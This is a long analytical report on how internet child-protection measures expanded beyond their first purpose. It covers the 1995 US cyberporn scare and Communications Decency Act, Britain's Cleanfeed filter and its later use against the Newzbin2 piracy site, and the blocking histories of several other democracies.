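# Child-protection laws on the internet and what their history predicts for rules on generative AI

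## The question and how an expansion can be recognised

Child-protection laws for the internet restrict what people can publish, see or send online to keep minors from harm. Since the 1990s governments have used them to make internet providers filter websites, to press companies to scan files for images of abuse, and to make sites check visitors' ages. In 2025 and 2026 legislators wrote similar rules for generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or conversation on request.

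All these measures draw on a child-protection appeal, an argument for a restriction that rests mainly on the protection of minors. Few politicians like to vote against such an argument, and critics have long suspected that it leads to laws that go further than anyone first proposed. On this view, a filter against abuse images ends up blocking other things, and an age check for pornography becomes an identity check for everybody. Defenders answer that many of the measures stayed within the limits their sponsors set, and that the harms to children are real. Both sides are making claims about what happened after particular laws passed, and checking those claims requires a definition of expansion. Here it means the growth of a measure beyond its first purpose, in the content it covers, the people it burdens or the monitoring it requires.

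### The American alarm of 1995

In the summer of 1995 Time magazine put "cyberporn" on its cover. The story relied on a forthcoming Georgetown Law Journal study by Marty Rimm, an undergraduate at Carnegie Mellon University. On June 26 Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that 83.5 percent of 900,000 images, all of them on the internet, were pornographic. That percentage was the study's most quoted number. Grassley's speech and Time's article appear in the Congressional Record under the heading *Cyberporn* (1995).

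Grassley had joined two unrelated numbers, which Time had printed in consecutive sentences. The 83.5 percent was a share of the pictures in certain picture-posting newsgroups on Usenet, a network of public discussion boards. The 900,000 (exactly 917,410) were items that Rimm's team had counted in its survey of adult bulletin boards, private dial-up services that charged customers and asked for proof of age. The same article reported that pornographic image files made up about 3 percent of Usenet messages and that Usenet made up 11.5 percent of internet traffic, which together imply that these files were roughly a third of one percent of internet traffic. That estimate is too low because picture files are large. Counted in bytes, Rimm's figures come to about 2.5 percent of traffic on the internet's main trunk lines.

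The criticism came within days. Donna Hoffman and Thomas Novak of Vanderbilt University posted a long critique online, *A Detailed Analysis of the Conceptual, Logical, and Methodological Flaws* (1995), and Rimm posted a reply. Mike Godwin, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that most of the data came from 68 adult bulletin boards and could not support conclusions about computer networks in general. In *journoporn*, he called this the abstract's "biggest howler". R Street's *The 'cyberporn' scare of 1995, and the early Web's corrective power* recalls that Godwin compared it to surveying the adult bookshops of Times Square and applying the results to Barnes & Noble. According to EFF's *TIME Magazine's Moral Mazes*, Hoffman had warned Time's reporter, Philip Elmer-DeWitt, before the story ran. Elmer-DeWitt told the Associated Press, in *Internet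 Porn Survey Debated* (1995), that he had cut a sentence distinguishing the bulletin boards from the internet because it was clunky. Twenty years later, in *Finding Marty Rimm* (2015), he called the story by far the worst of his career.

The Senate voted on the Communications Decency Act on June 14, twelve days before Grassley's speech, so a bad number cannot have frightened Congress into a bad law. Senator James Exon of Nebraska had introduced the act on February 1, according to EFF's timeline, and by Time's account most people had given it up for dead by early June. Exon revived it with a blue folder of printed pictures, which he invited colleagues to inspect at his desk. Elmer-DeWitt later remembered the folder as holding Rimm's findings. But on the day of the vote, Exon described the pictures in the Congressional Record (1995) as "copied off the free Internet only last week", and Time's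 article that summer also reported that a friend of Exon's had downloaded them.

The Senate adopted the measure by 84 votes to 16. It set fines of up to $100,000 and prison terms of up to two years for people who knowingly made obscene material available or sent indecent material to minors, The Spokesman-Review reported. The telecommunications bill containing it passed the next day, and President Clinton signed the final version in 1996, though the Supreme Court later struck down the indecency provisions. Rimm's study cannot explain the Senate vote, but it may have helped the bill advance between the vote and the signing.

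### Was it a moral panic?

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularised the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a 1972 book about the British reaction to scuffles in seaside towns between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Cohen described a sequence that begins when a group or condition comes to look like a threat to society's values and newspapers present it in stereotyped form. Editors, clergy and politicians then take up positions, experts offer remedies, and the matter fades or changes shape, sometimes leaving new laws behind. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda turned this into five criteria: heightened concern, hostility towards those held responsible, a fair degree of consensus that the threat is real, disproportion between the alarm and the harm, and volatility, meaning that the alarm rises and subsides quickly.

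The 1995 debate clearly meets only some of the criteria. Concern and hostility are evident in Exon's warning that "pornographers, pedophiles and predators" were gaining a foothold. Consensus is doubtful. The Senate was nearly unanimous, but in a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans, 42 percent favoured federal control of sexual content on computer networks and 48 percent opposed it. Volatility fits the press coverage better than the bill, since Exon said he had first introduced a version of it nearly a year before. Grassley's use of the inflated 83.5 percent figure is a very clear case of disproportion.

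But an inflated statistic about pornography is little guide to how much harm children were suffering, and the main objection to the concept of "moral panic" is that it can be used to dismiss a problem. The same Time article that spread the bad number also reported that police had arrested some 40 people in 14 states for exchanging child pornography online, and that the head of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children knew of 10 or 12 prominent cases in a year of children lured through the internet. One commercial bulletin board offered more than 5,000 pictures of nude prepubescent children. These numbers were perhaps small beside the 800,000 children reported missing each year, but the harm was real. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington made a related objection in 1986, arguing that calling a reaction disproportionate requires a standard of proportion, which writers on moral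 panics seldom supply. Cohen himself later insisted that the label does not imply that nothing happened.

So the word "panic" is worth using only for public alarm that someone has shown to be out of proportion to the measured harm. Even then it shows less than people on either side tend to suppose, because a law passed in a panic may stay narrow for decades, while a law against a proven and terrible harm may grow. The size of a problem also doesn't determine the right remedy. Steve Shapiro, legal director of the American Civil Liberties Union, told the writer Lynne Christensen that even a valid study would not have supported censorship as the answer.

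### Illegal material and material harmful to minors

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual images of children, and nearly every country makes it a crime to produce or possess them. "Harmful to minors" is an American legal phrase for material, usually ordinary pornography, that adults may lawfully see but that a law keeps from children. In American law, obscenity is sexual material so offensive by community standards, and so lacking in serious value, that the Constitution does not protect its distribution even to adults.

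The distinction matters because it determines how a law affects lawful users. An internet provider can block a known abuse image without asking who wants it, since no member of the public may have it. A measure against CSAM can therefore, in principle, leave lawful users alone, and if it blocks a lawful page, that is either a mistake or a change of purpose. A measure that keeps pornography or other material harmful to minors from children, but not from adults, requires someone to check users' ages, so it places some burden on adults from the start.

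Political argument tends to blur the material used to justify a law with the material the law covers, as Exon's speech shows. He described the pictures in the blue folder as showing "torture, child abuse, and bestiality". But the amendment's ban on sending things to minors covered anything "indecent", a vaguer term that includes much milder material, and indecent speech is lawful among adults. Another clause covered harassment, and Senator Carl Levin complained that it could bring two years in prison for a "filthy comment" meant to annoy.

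### Expansion to new content, to adults and into monitoring

A measure expands to new content when it begins with one category of material and later covers another. Showing this requires a baseline, taken from the text of the law and its sponsors' stated purpose, and a later statute, court order, regulation or blocking list that goes beyond it. Overblocking, where a filter blocks a lawful page by accident, does harm, sometimes a lot of it. But if the operator corrects the error when someone points it out, the measure's purpose has not changed.

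A law expands to adults when people it was not meant to restrict lose access or have to identify themselves to keep it. Senator Joseph Biden warned in 1995 that, on a network where one message goes to thousands of strangers at once, banning whatever might reach a child amounts to banning it outright. Exon assured the Senate that the measure left speech between consenting adults alone. The Justice Department, commenting on a draft from the week before, wrote that it would regulate such speech, because the offence did not depend on the sender's knowing the recipient's age. Good evidence of this kind of expansion would be a count of adults turned away, of services that withdrew, or of sites newly required to check ages. The baseline matters here too, because an age check meant for pornography sites is working as designed when it inconveniences their adult visitors, but is an expansion when it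 is applied to a general discussion forum.

Expansion into monitoring occurs when a measure leads companies or officials to inspect messages or record identities that they previously left alone. One form is function creep, in which a system built for one purpose is used for another. A legislature can encourage a great deal of monitoring without requiring any, so expansion can come from a statute's incentives as well as its duties. The Exon amendment, for example, did not order anyone to read their customers' messages, but it offered a defence to anyone who took "reasonable, effective and appropriate actions" to restrict access. Its sponsors also wanted to undo a New York ruling, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, under which a service that screened for obscenities became liable as a publisher for its users' defamatory statements.

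Each of these three can change without the others. Biden preferred a rival proposal by Senator Patrick Leahy, which asked the government to study blocking tools that parents could install. It carried no prison penalties and did not restrict adults. But it covered more kinds of content than Exon's amendment, because Biden wanted the tools to screen out violent material as well, including instructions for making bombs.

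### How one law can make the next more likely

"Slippery slope" usually refers to a fallacy. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) that it can also be an ordinary causal claim that adopting measure A makes measure B more likely. When he later serialised the article on The Volokh Conspiracy as *Slippery Slope June*, he stressed that this can happen in many ways, many of which have little to do with what people usually picture when they hear the phrase. The child-protection examples below are invented.

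One measure can make the next cheaper. In a Volokh Conspiracy post on cost-lowering slopes, Volokh gives the example of gun registration, which might make later confiscation more likely. Online, a country might spend millions on equipment to block abuse images and then need only an afternoon to block gambling sites too.

A law can also change attitudes, because people judge what is acceptable partly by what is already legal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who favoured banning guns and defended a ban on assault weapons as a way to get the public used to regulation. Voters who have shown a passport to enter adult sites for five years might find it normal to show one to join a chess forum.

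Tolerance of small changes, by contrast, can expand a rule without changing anyone's opinion, because people do not organise against changes they consider trivial. A school might extend its nudity filter to lingerie, then swimwear, then a museum's life-drawing page, without any single addition prompting a campaign. Political momentum depends on reputation. A group that wins a law on pornography looks more influential, so legislators who ignored its bill on violent games become willing to talk to it.

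Legal precedent is the mechanism lawyers worry about most. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* points out that rules are vague at the edges, so each ruling can extend a rule slightly further than the last. If a court upholds age checks for video sites, for example, the next judge may see no reason to treat an online bookshop differently. Senators took this possibility seriously in 1995, when Orrin Hatch, chair of the Judiciary Committee, had Exon confirm on the record that the amendment's rules on providers' liability would set no precedent for copyright.

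Volokh describes another mechanism, which bears directly on monitoring. *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2022) uses marijuana as an example. Some people would rather it stayed legal, but once it is banned, they want the ban enforced. Suppose a legislature of 100 members is choosing among no age rule for websites, a weak rule that requires visitors to tick a box, and a strict rule that requires them to show identity documents.

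| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | No rule | Strict rule | Weak rule |
| 15 | No rule | Weak rule | Strict rule |
| 30 | Weak rule | No rule | Strict rule |
| 25 | Strict rule | Weak rule | No rule |

In a straight vote between no rule and the strict rule, the strict rule loses 75 to 25. If the legislature first votes on the weak rule, that passes 55 to 45. A motion the next year to replace it with the strict rule also passes 55 to 45, because the 30 members who think an unenforced law is worse than none join the strict rule's 25 original supporters. The legislature has then adopted a rule that three quarters of its members would have rejected in a straight vote against no rule, although nobody lied or changed their mind.

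### Telling a cause from a sequence

All of this shows how an earlier law could cause a later one, but not that any particular law did. If a country blocks abuse images in one year and pirated films five years later, the film studios may have been lobbying all along and would have got their law anyway. A new technology or a single scandal can also produce both laws. A narrow early law might even prevent a broader one by satisfying the people who were demanding action.

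Timing can at least rule out a cause, as it does for Rimm's study and the Senate vote. The best evidence for a cause is a trace of its mechanism. If the first measure led to the second by making it cheaper, the second should use the first one's equipment or lists, and officials should have mentioned the saving. If it did so by setting a precedent, judges should cite the earlier ruling for a point they needed. If it changed attitudes, polls taken before and after should show the change. If countries without the first measure adopted the second at about the same rate as countries with it, the first probably contributed little. The count also has to include measures that stayed narrow, because a list of only the laws that grew will make growth look inevitable.

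The Communications Decency Act can be used to test this, because it extended an older child-protection measure. Congress had already restricted "dial-a-porn", recorded sexual messages sold by telephone, and Exon said the amendment was meant to apply the existing rules on telephones and mail to computers. The link is unusually well documented, since the amendment rewrote the same section of the same statute, and Exon cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Sable*, a dial-a-porn case, as proof that requiring sellers to keep children out was constitutional. It is uncertain whether Congress would have acted without the older measure. The telephone rules gave Exon a text and a precedent, but they had been law for years, and according to Time, the blue folder rescued the bill.

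## How the British blocking system for abuse images came to block other material

Britain has one of the best-documented cases of an internet blocking system being used beyond its original purpose. In 2004 BT, the country's largest internet provider, built a filter to stop its customers from opening known images of child abuse. In 2011 a judge ordered BT to use the same filter against a website for pirated films, and explained in writing why this was cheap and practical.

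### The Internet Watch Foundation and Cleanfeed

The internet industry founded the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in 1996, after the government threatened to prosecute providers if they did not regulate themselves. *Internet Censorship in the United Kingdom* (McIntyre, 2018) describes in detail what followed. McIntyre, a critic of the system, lectures in law at University College Dublin and chairs the civil-liberties group Digital Rights Ireland.

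The IWF began as a hotline where members of the public reported abuse images. Its analysts judged the reports, and member companies had to delete whatever they hosted. Most early complaints concerned single Usenet posts. In 2003, under pressure from the Home Office (the interior ministry), the IWF started requiring members to drop whole newsgroups if they regularly contained abuse images or had names that seemed to condone paedophilia. Critics objected that most of the posts in these groups were lawful. Keith Mitchell, who had helped set up the IWF, complained of "mission creep" in The Register's *IWF reforms could pave way for UK net censorship*. The police had originally wanted 133 newsgroups blocked, and the founders had refused on principle to block any. By 2006 the list had 270. The IWF was still targeting abuse images, and it knowingly accepted the overblocking.

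Meanwhile, abuse images were moving from Usenet to websites, mostly on foreign servers beyond the IWF's reach. From 2001 the Home Office pressed providers to block such sites inside their own networks. BT's system went live in June 2004 and reportedly cost £1 million. It became known as Cleanfeed, although another company owned the trade mark.

BT's system works in two stages. Every request for a web page goes to a numerical address that identifies a server, and one server may hold thousands of unrelated pages. BT's equipment first compares that number with the numbers of servers known to hold a listed page. Nearly all requests match none of these and go straight through. The rest go to a proxy, a computer between the customer and the site. The proxy reads the full web address and refuses the request only if that exact address is on the list. Sending all traffic through a proxy would have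 cost far too much, and blocking by number alone would have cut off every innocent page on the same server.

The IWF supplied the list, which held about 500 addresses at any time and changed twice a day. It did not publish the list, which would have served as a directory of abuse images. It seldom told site owners that their sites were listed, and providers were free to show customers a fake error message instead of an explanation, which many did. Anyone determined could get round the filter. Peter Robbins, the IWF's chief executive, told The Register that its purpose was to keep ordinary people from stumbling on illegal pictures, and that committed paedophiles would always find a way. BT designed the system to keep no record of who had tried to open a blocked page, although the police had shown some interest in having one.

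No statute required any of this, but the Home Office made clear that it would legislate if providers did not all join voluntarily. Some small providers held out. In 2009 Ofcom, the communications regulator, found in a survey that the blocking covered more than 98 percent of home connections, and the Home Office dropped its plans for a law.

### A prediction and a blocked encyclopedia page

In 2006, when coverage was about 90 percent, the law professor Lilian Edwards noticed a parliamentary answer in which the Home Office set a deadline of the end of 2007 for the rest. In *From child porn to China, in one Cleanfeed*, Edwards (2006) did not object to blocking abuse images, but she worried that the same equipment could block anything, that outsiders could not inspect the list, and that it could be extended without a statute or a court order. Providers were private companies, so their decisions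 were not open to judicial review, and they had commercial reasons to comply. The Home Office had already admitted considering a request to block sites that "glorified terrorism" before Parliament had made such material a crime, and said it liked to keep its "flexibility". Edwards thought the result might be "the most perfectly invisible censorship mechanism ever invented".

The IWF did accept some accountability in 2001, when it declared that it would act as a public body bound by the Human Rights Act. McIntyre notes that this opened its decisions to challenge in court. But the declaration did not cover the providers, and a site owner who never learned of a listing had no reason to challenge it.

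The system attracted wide attention in December 2008, when the IWF listed a Wikipedia article about *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German band Scorpions whose original cover showed a naked prepubescent girl. Six providers began sending all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few proxies, according to The Register's *IWF pulls Wikipedia from child porn blacklist* (2008), and some of them blocked the article's text along with the picture. The proxies made huge numbers of British readers appear to share a few IP addresses. Wikipedia's administrators could no longer tell vandals from other users, so they barred unregistered people in most of the country from editing.

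The IWF withdrew the listing within days. It still considered the image potentially illegal, but cited the image's age and wide availability, and conceded that the block had had the opposite of its intended effect. *Why the IWF was wrong to lift its ban on a Wikipedia*, an editorial from the legal news service OUT-LAW, argued that the withdrawal was a mistake because the IWF exists to make indecent images of children less available.

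The episode caused problems for Wikipedia's editors, but it is a poor example of the system expanding to other material, because the IWF was applying its usual test to a picture that arguably failed it. The wider damage came from the way providers handled a listing on such a busy site. The speed of the correction depended on the site's fame, and the owner of an obscure page might never have discovered the block. The IWF later added an appeal procedure, with a retired High Court judge as the last stage. Nobody had used it by the time McIntyre wrote, perhaps because there were few errors or because few people knew they had anything to appeal.

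### Newzbin2

Newzbin was a members' site that indexed Usenet and helped people reassemble pirated films that uploaders had split into many small messages. Hollywood studios won a copyright case against its owner in March 2010, and the site closed. An almost identical site, Newzbin2, soon appeared at the same address, with anonymous operators and a company registered in the Seychelles. The studios had nobody within reach to sue, so they applied for an order against BT. They relied on section 97A of the copyright act, which lets the High Court issue an injunction against a provider that has "actual knowledge" of someone using its service to infringe copyright.

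According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's case digest, *Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp. v. British Telecommunications PLC* (2011), the studios asked BT to block Newzbin2 as it already blocked the pages on the IWF's list. BT opposed the application on almost every available ground, and Mr Justice Arnold rejected all its arguments in July 2011.

The filter's existence helped the studios legally as well as practically. European law forbade courts to impose a general duty to monitor traffic, but Arnold held that passive, automated filtering aimed at one named site did not amount to such a duty. Human-rights law also requires any restriction on free expression to be clear and foreseeable, which would have been harder to achieve in an order to invent a filter. Arnold found this order precise enough, partly because it required BT to apply "an existing technical solution", in Loeb & Loeb's words,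 to a specific purpose.

Meale (2011), in *NewzBin2*, sets out BT's practical objections. BT said that users would evade the block. Arnold replied that some would lack the skill, that others would decide the extra cost was not worth it, and that the order would be justified even if it stopped only a minority. BT also warned that many similar claims would follow. Arnold doubted it, because the studios had needed two expensive legal actions to reach this point and other copyright owners would save their money for the worst offenders.

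Arnold settled the terms in October. BT had estimated that blocking the site would cost about £5,000, plus £100 for each later notification, and he called this "modest and proportionate". *Court Gives UK ISP BT 14 Days to Block the Newzbin2 Piracy* (MarkJ, 2011) quotes his reasoning that BT had to pay because it made its profit from a service that the infringers used. The order, printed in SCL's *Newzbin Block* (2011), applies to customers whose connections already ran through Cleanfeed, and BT complies if it "uses the system known as Cleanfeed".

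The final order was wider than the studios' first draft, which SCL's *Online Copyright Infringement* (2011) reproduces. Newzbin2's operators had released software for getting round the block, and Arnold said that an order confined to the site itself would be "too easily circumvented to be effective", according to Advanced Television's *BT ordered to block filesharing site within 2 weeks*. He therefore extended it to any other address used mainly to reach Newzbin2, and let the studios notify BT of these without returning to court each time. This resembles Volokh's enforcement-need mechanism on a small scale, since the judge seemed to prefer a broader block to one that nobody could enforce.

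Copyright owners had won similar orders on 17 further occasions by June 2018, when Lord Sumption gave judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Cartier International AG and others v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018). That is few for nearly seven years, though an order can cover any new address the site moves to. In 2014 Arnold also granted the first blocking orders to protect trade marks, although Parliament had never passed a specific blocking provision for them. The orders went to the companies behind Cartier watches and Montblanc pens, which had found some 46,000 websites selling counterfeits of their goods.

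### The police list and the household filters

In 2008 and again in 2011, the Home Office suggested adding terrorist material to the IWF's list. The IWF resisted because it feared damage to its reputation and higher costs, either of which might undermine its work on child abuse.

So the government made a separate list. A pilot ran from November 2008 to February 2011, and the scheme resumed that July. A specialist police unit looks for foreign web pages that it believes break British terrorism law, and prosecutors review at least some of them. Companies that sell filtering software then receive the addresses under a confidentiality agreement. The first users were public institutions such as schools and libraries. By 2013 the list held about 1,000 addresses, twice as many as the IWF's. McIntyre, who pieced the procedure together largely from freedom-of-information requests, found that nobody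 notifies the owner of a listed site and that there is no way to appeal.

Terrorist material is also much harder to judge than abuse images. Under the official guidance, officials consider whether a page is aimed mainly at extremists, so they might list a video on a militant forum but not the same video on a news site. McIntyre had already argued in a doctoral thesis, *Internet blocking law and governance in the United Kingdom* (2014), that Cleanfeed was a best case whose peculiar features made it a poor argument for blocking anything else.

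The household filters had a different origin. Since 2004, the year Cleanfeed began, mobile operators had blocked adult material for customers who had not proved their age. In 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron campaigned against children's access to online pornography, and the major fixed-line providers agreed to make every subscriber choose whether to switch on a filter for material unsuitable for children. The main operators of public wifi, with over 90 percent of that market, agreed to impose such filters on everybody who used their networks, so adults there could not refuse the filter as home subscribers could. For home connections, this was a large step from blocking images that nobody may possess to blocking material that is harmful to minors but legal for adults to see.

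*Filtering in the UK* (Dunt, 2014) attributes the agreement to Cameron's framing, which made any provider that hesitated seem to be defending the sexualisation of childhood. The filters blocked much more than pornography. Dunt lists the children's helpline Childline, the Samaritans and the website of Claire Perry, the member of parliament who had led the call for filtering, among the blocked sites.

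Once these filters existed, the police list could be added to them. In March 2014 James Brokenshire, a Home Office minister, told the Financial Times that providers would also need to act against "unsavoury" pages, even if they were legal. Sources close to the providers told Dunt that the government had asked the companies to block extremist pages for all customers, and Dunt's impression was that the companies were insisting on a court order first. In November 2014 BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media instead agreed to add the police list to their optional household filters, which were active for about 6 percent of BT's subscribers and 30 to 40 percent of Sky's. A filter that a parent had switched on to block pornography now also blocked a secret list of terrorist pages. This was function creep, but it did not affect most BT or Sky customers.

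### The list as an alarm

The schools project used the IWF's list for a new purpose without changing its contents. In 2006 the South West Grid for Learning, which serves schools in that region, began a pilot in 2,500 of them. The Home Office supervised the pilot, and the IWF gave permission for it. If a pupil or teacher tried to open a listed page, the system automatically reported the attempt to the police, which BT had designed its own filter to make impossible.

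Over ten years the system produced 12 reports. Two were false alarms, one led to a criminal charge and one to a caution. In the other eight cases the evidence was too weak or prosecution was not in the public interest. If all the schools ran it for the whole decade, that averages roughly one report per school every 2,000 years.

McIntyre finds it hard to see how monitoring everyone in 2,500 schools for one charge could be proportionate. The single charge can also support the opposite view, since a system that reports only attempts to reach a few hundred illegal pages disturbs very few people, and staff and pupils expect less privacy on a school network than at home. The police would also want to know about a teacher who looks for such pages at work. But the IWF compiled the list to protect people from opening these pages by accident, and under the alarm system the same accident is grounds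 for suspicion. The project has since become a commercial product, ICAlert, which schools can buy as a device. It also carries the police's terrorism list and reports attempts to reach either kind of page, so the surveillance now covers material that people are much more likely to look up out of curiosity or for coursework.

### What expanded

The IWF's list itself did not expand to cover other material. It remained limited to indecent images of children under a 1978 statute, and was narrower than the criminal law because the IWF left out drawings and other non-photographic images, fearing that including them would swamp the system and lose public support. Dunt wrote that criminally obscene material had been added to the list, but this conflicts with McIntyre's account. The confusion may have arisen because the IWF for years had duties concerning obscene adult material, extreme pornography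 and hate speech. It had taken these on reluctantly and had dropped them all by mid-2017.

The IWF did become more active within its field. In 2014 it began searching the public web for abuse images instead of only waiting for complaints. It also compiled a list of digital fingerprints that companies could use to recognise known pictures. But it declined to search file-sharing networks, where it would have had to watch individual users. Its permission for the schools project is the main exception to this caution.

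Use of the technology expanded largely because extending it cost so little. BT reportedly spent £1 million on Cleanfeed and expected to spend £5,000, or 0.5% as much, on pointing it at Newzbin2. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* gives a similar example with street cameras. A majority might like the idea of automatic face recognition but reject it as too expensive, then adopt it once a more modest scheme has paid for the cameras. Lord Sumption described nearly the same thing in 2018. He wrote that the providers did not object to paying for blocking equipment and its management, because they would have had most of those costs anyway, "for example to block access to child abuse images" or to offer parental controls. They disputed only the extra cost of each order, which the UK Supreme Court found modest and transferred to the rights holders.

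Without Cleanfeed the studios might still have won, but probably later, and BT would have had a stronger argument about cost. Section 97A implemented a European directive of 2001 and became law in 2003, the year before BT switched its filter on. Lord Sumption also thought that English judges could have made such orders under much older principles, and cited an 1871 case about counterfeit cigars in a London dock. The legal authority for blocking Newzbin2 therefore came from commercial law, though the blocking used a system built for child protection. Precedent mattered later, when the copyright orders became a model for the trade-mark ones.

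The political habit is harder to measure. Ministers used much the same method in 1996, from 2001 to 2009, and again in 2013 and 2014. They asked a few large companies for a voluntary agreement and hinted at a law or public embarrassment if the companies refused. Four firms had 92 percent of the home broadband market in 2015, so a handful of meetings could cover nearly the whole country. Volokh argues that experience with one measure can make a second easier, and ministers gave slight evidence of this when they wrote of "learning from" the IWF in the government's 2015 counter-extremism strategy. Yet McIntyre links the preference for self-regulation to a wider British taste for contracting out that dates from the Thatcher years, so ministers might have acted this way without the IWF's example. Without polls from before and after 2004, any effect on public attitudes is conjecture.

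Edwards was right that people would find other uses for the filter. She feared secret additions at a minister's request, but the IWF turned that request down. Film studios obtained the copyright orders in open court, with published reasons that BT could contest. The police list is closest to what she described, but in private homes it reached only subscribers who had a family filter switched on.

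## How often blocking expanded in other countries

Britain may be a misleading guide to other countries because it had a few large providers, a government that preferred private agreements, and a court case that documented the reuse of its filter. A fairer test starts with a group of countries that researchers selected for reasons other than problems with their filters.

### Twenty-one democracies, 2004 to 2012

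The widest comparison is *Internet censorship in liberal democracies* (Busch, Theiner and Breindl, 2017), a chapter in Schwanholz, Graham and Stoll's *Managing Democracy in the Digital Age* (2018). It uses official documents and digests of law from 21 liberal democracies to record every scheme that restricted access to some kind of online content for a country's internet users in general. It sorts the schemes by who made the rules: companies alone, companies together with the state, or the state through legislation.

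The count of blocking schemes rose from four in 2004 to 33 in 2012. Denmark and France had four each, and Austria and Iceland had none. The other 17 countries had one or two each, which implies nine with one and eight with two. Seventeen of the 21 countries blocked abuse images. Of the 19 with any scheme, only Greece and Spain did not. Five countries blocked gambling sites, always under legislation. Copyright blocking came in all three forms. If each scheme dealt with a single kind of material, at most 11 of the 33 covered copyright or other material.

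Copyright blocking was more widespread than Busch and colleagues reported, because they left out blocks that courts ordered in individual cases, such as the Newzbin2 order against BT. Their figure for abuse images seems to include Germany, whose blocking law never took effect.

Blocking schemes for gambling and copyright multiplied only after schemes for abuse images had appeared, and Busch and colleagues call the fight against abuse images an important "driver and catalyst" for further regulation. But they note that nobody had yet established whether the later schemes used the earlier equipment, and that an industry code and a statute might well need different equipment. Greece and Spain started with material other than abuse images.

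The chapter looks for political explanations, partly using Arend Lijphart's distinction between democracies where a bare majority governs and those where parties share power. One pattern is geographical. Britain, Ireland and the countries of North America tended to leave blocking to companies, while most other EU members, along with Australia and New Zealand, preferred legislation or joint schemes. Politics may therefore predict what form blocking takes, but it can hardly predict whether a democracy blocks at all, since 19 of the 21 did and two exceptions are too few to reveal a pattern.

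### Seven national histories

The table shows what happened to seven national measures that governments justified at least partly as protecting children. Years are counted from the first measure to each later use.

| Country | First purpose | Later uses | Years between | What drove or stopped the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Abuse images (2011) | Investment fraud (by 2013), gambling (2019) | 2 and 8 | A broad legal power open to many agencies; political opposition stopped a mandatory filter |
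| Denmark | Abuse images (2005) | Copyright (2006), gambling (2012), medicines and extremism (by 2021) | 1 to 16 | Court orders and a licensing law |
| France | Abuse images (2011) | Terrorism (2014), drug sales (2025) | 3 and 14 | Parliament amended the original provision |
| Germany | Abuse images (2009) | None under this law | None | A petition and a new coalition; repeal in 2011 |
| New Zealand | Abuse images (2010) | None | None in 16 years | A narrow code with outside oversight; Parliament rejected a wider filter |
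| Russia | Abuse images, drugs and suicide (2012) | Copyright and calls to protest (2013), war reporting (2022) | 1 to 10 | A government trying to control its opponents |
| Turkey | Eight kinds of offence, from child abuse to insulting Atatürk (2007) | Privacy (2014), national security (2015) | 7 and 8 | Leaks about corruption, then security fears |

### France and Germany

France and Germany debated nearly the same measure at the same time, with opposite results. In *Internet filtering trends in liberal democracies*, Wright and Breindl (2013) counted the statements for and against blocking in 346 newspaper articles about the two debates.

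In Germany, the families minister persuaded five large providers to sign a blocking agreement in April 2009. Critics, including some who accepted blocking in principle, objected that it had no basis in legislation, so the government drafted a law, which parliament passed in June. Meanwhile, a petition against blocking collected 50,000 signatures in its first four days and 134,015 in total. Its supporters wanted the material deleted instead, under the slogan "Delete, don't block". They showed that most of it was on servers in countries such as the United States and the Netherlands, where it was illegal and where a message to the hosting company could get it deleted. Some conservative politicians tried to portray this position as indifference to children, which was hard to do because its supporters wanted the material removed.

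The liberal Free Democrats, who had promised to end blocking, joined the government that autumn, and the authorities never applied the law. At a parliamentary hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll Anhörung Rechtsausschuss* (2011), one expert said that the law's aim was plainly legitimate but that its proportionality was very doubtful, because a block leaves the pictures online and the violation of the child continues. The cabinet decided to give up the law in April 2011, according to *Internetsperren in Deutschland*, a briefing by the Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste). The law was formally repealed that December.

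Opponents of blocking dominated the press even more clearly in France than in Germany, but they lost. They made 168 statements to their rivals' 92, compared with 814 to 678 in Germany. Blocking was one clause in a broad security law, and the law's harshest critics focused on other clauses about foreign offenders and illegal settlements. In 2011 the Constitutional Council struck down a record 13 articles but let the police block abuse images without a court order.

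The provision then had no effect because ministers had not issued the decree it needed. In November 2014, after hundreds of French citizens had left to join jihadist groups in Syria, parliament extended it to cover incitement to terrorism and praise of terrorism. A decree in February 2015 put both kinds of blocking into effect together, so France had widened the law before blocking any sites under it. In 2025 a law on drug trafficking added online offers of drugs. A separate law of 2024 also allows France to block pornography sites that fail to check ages.

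The terrorism clause is the clearest case outside Britain of a child-protection measure being extended to another use, because parliament amended the same provision. But Wright and Breindl note that a French agreement of 2008 had already named terrorism and racial violence alongside abuse images. The 2011 law may have given officials a convenient place to put something they had wanted for years.

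The volume of blocking under the French power stayed fairly small. *Website blocking in the European Union* (Ververis, Lasota and colleagues, 2023) reports that the police made 18,177 requests between February and December 2019, of which only 420 were for blocking. The rest were for hosts to remove material or search engines to stop listing it. An official at the data-protection authority then checked the requests and published totals, but not the addresses. The media regulator, Arcom, took over this role in June 2022.

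### Denmark and the police filters

Danish internet providers began blocking child abuse images in 2005, using a police list. By 2010 Finland, Italy, Malta, Norway and Sweden had similar filters under a joint European police project, as McIntyre (2010) describes in *Blocking Child Pornography on the Internet*. The police decide which sites are illegal and providers block them, mostly under agreements that were voluntary in name but followed heavy pressure from the state.

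A Danish court ordered a provider to block a Russian music site in 2006, a year after the police filter began. Blocks on unlicensed gambling followed in 2012. Ververis and colleagues found that by 2021 the Danish telecoms association was publishing separate lists for copyright, gambling and medicines, with 754 entries in total. Providers also told the regulator that they blocked extremist sites and calls for terrorism.

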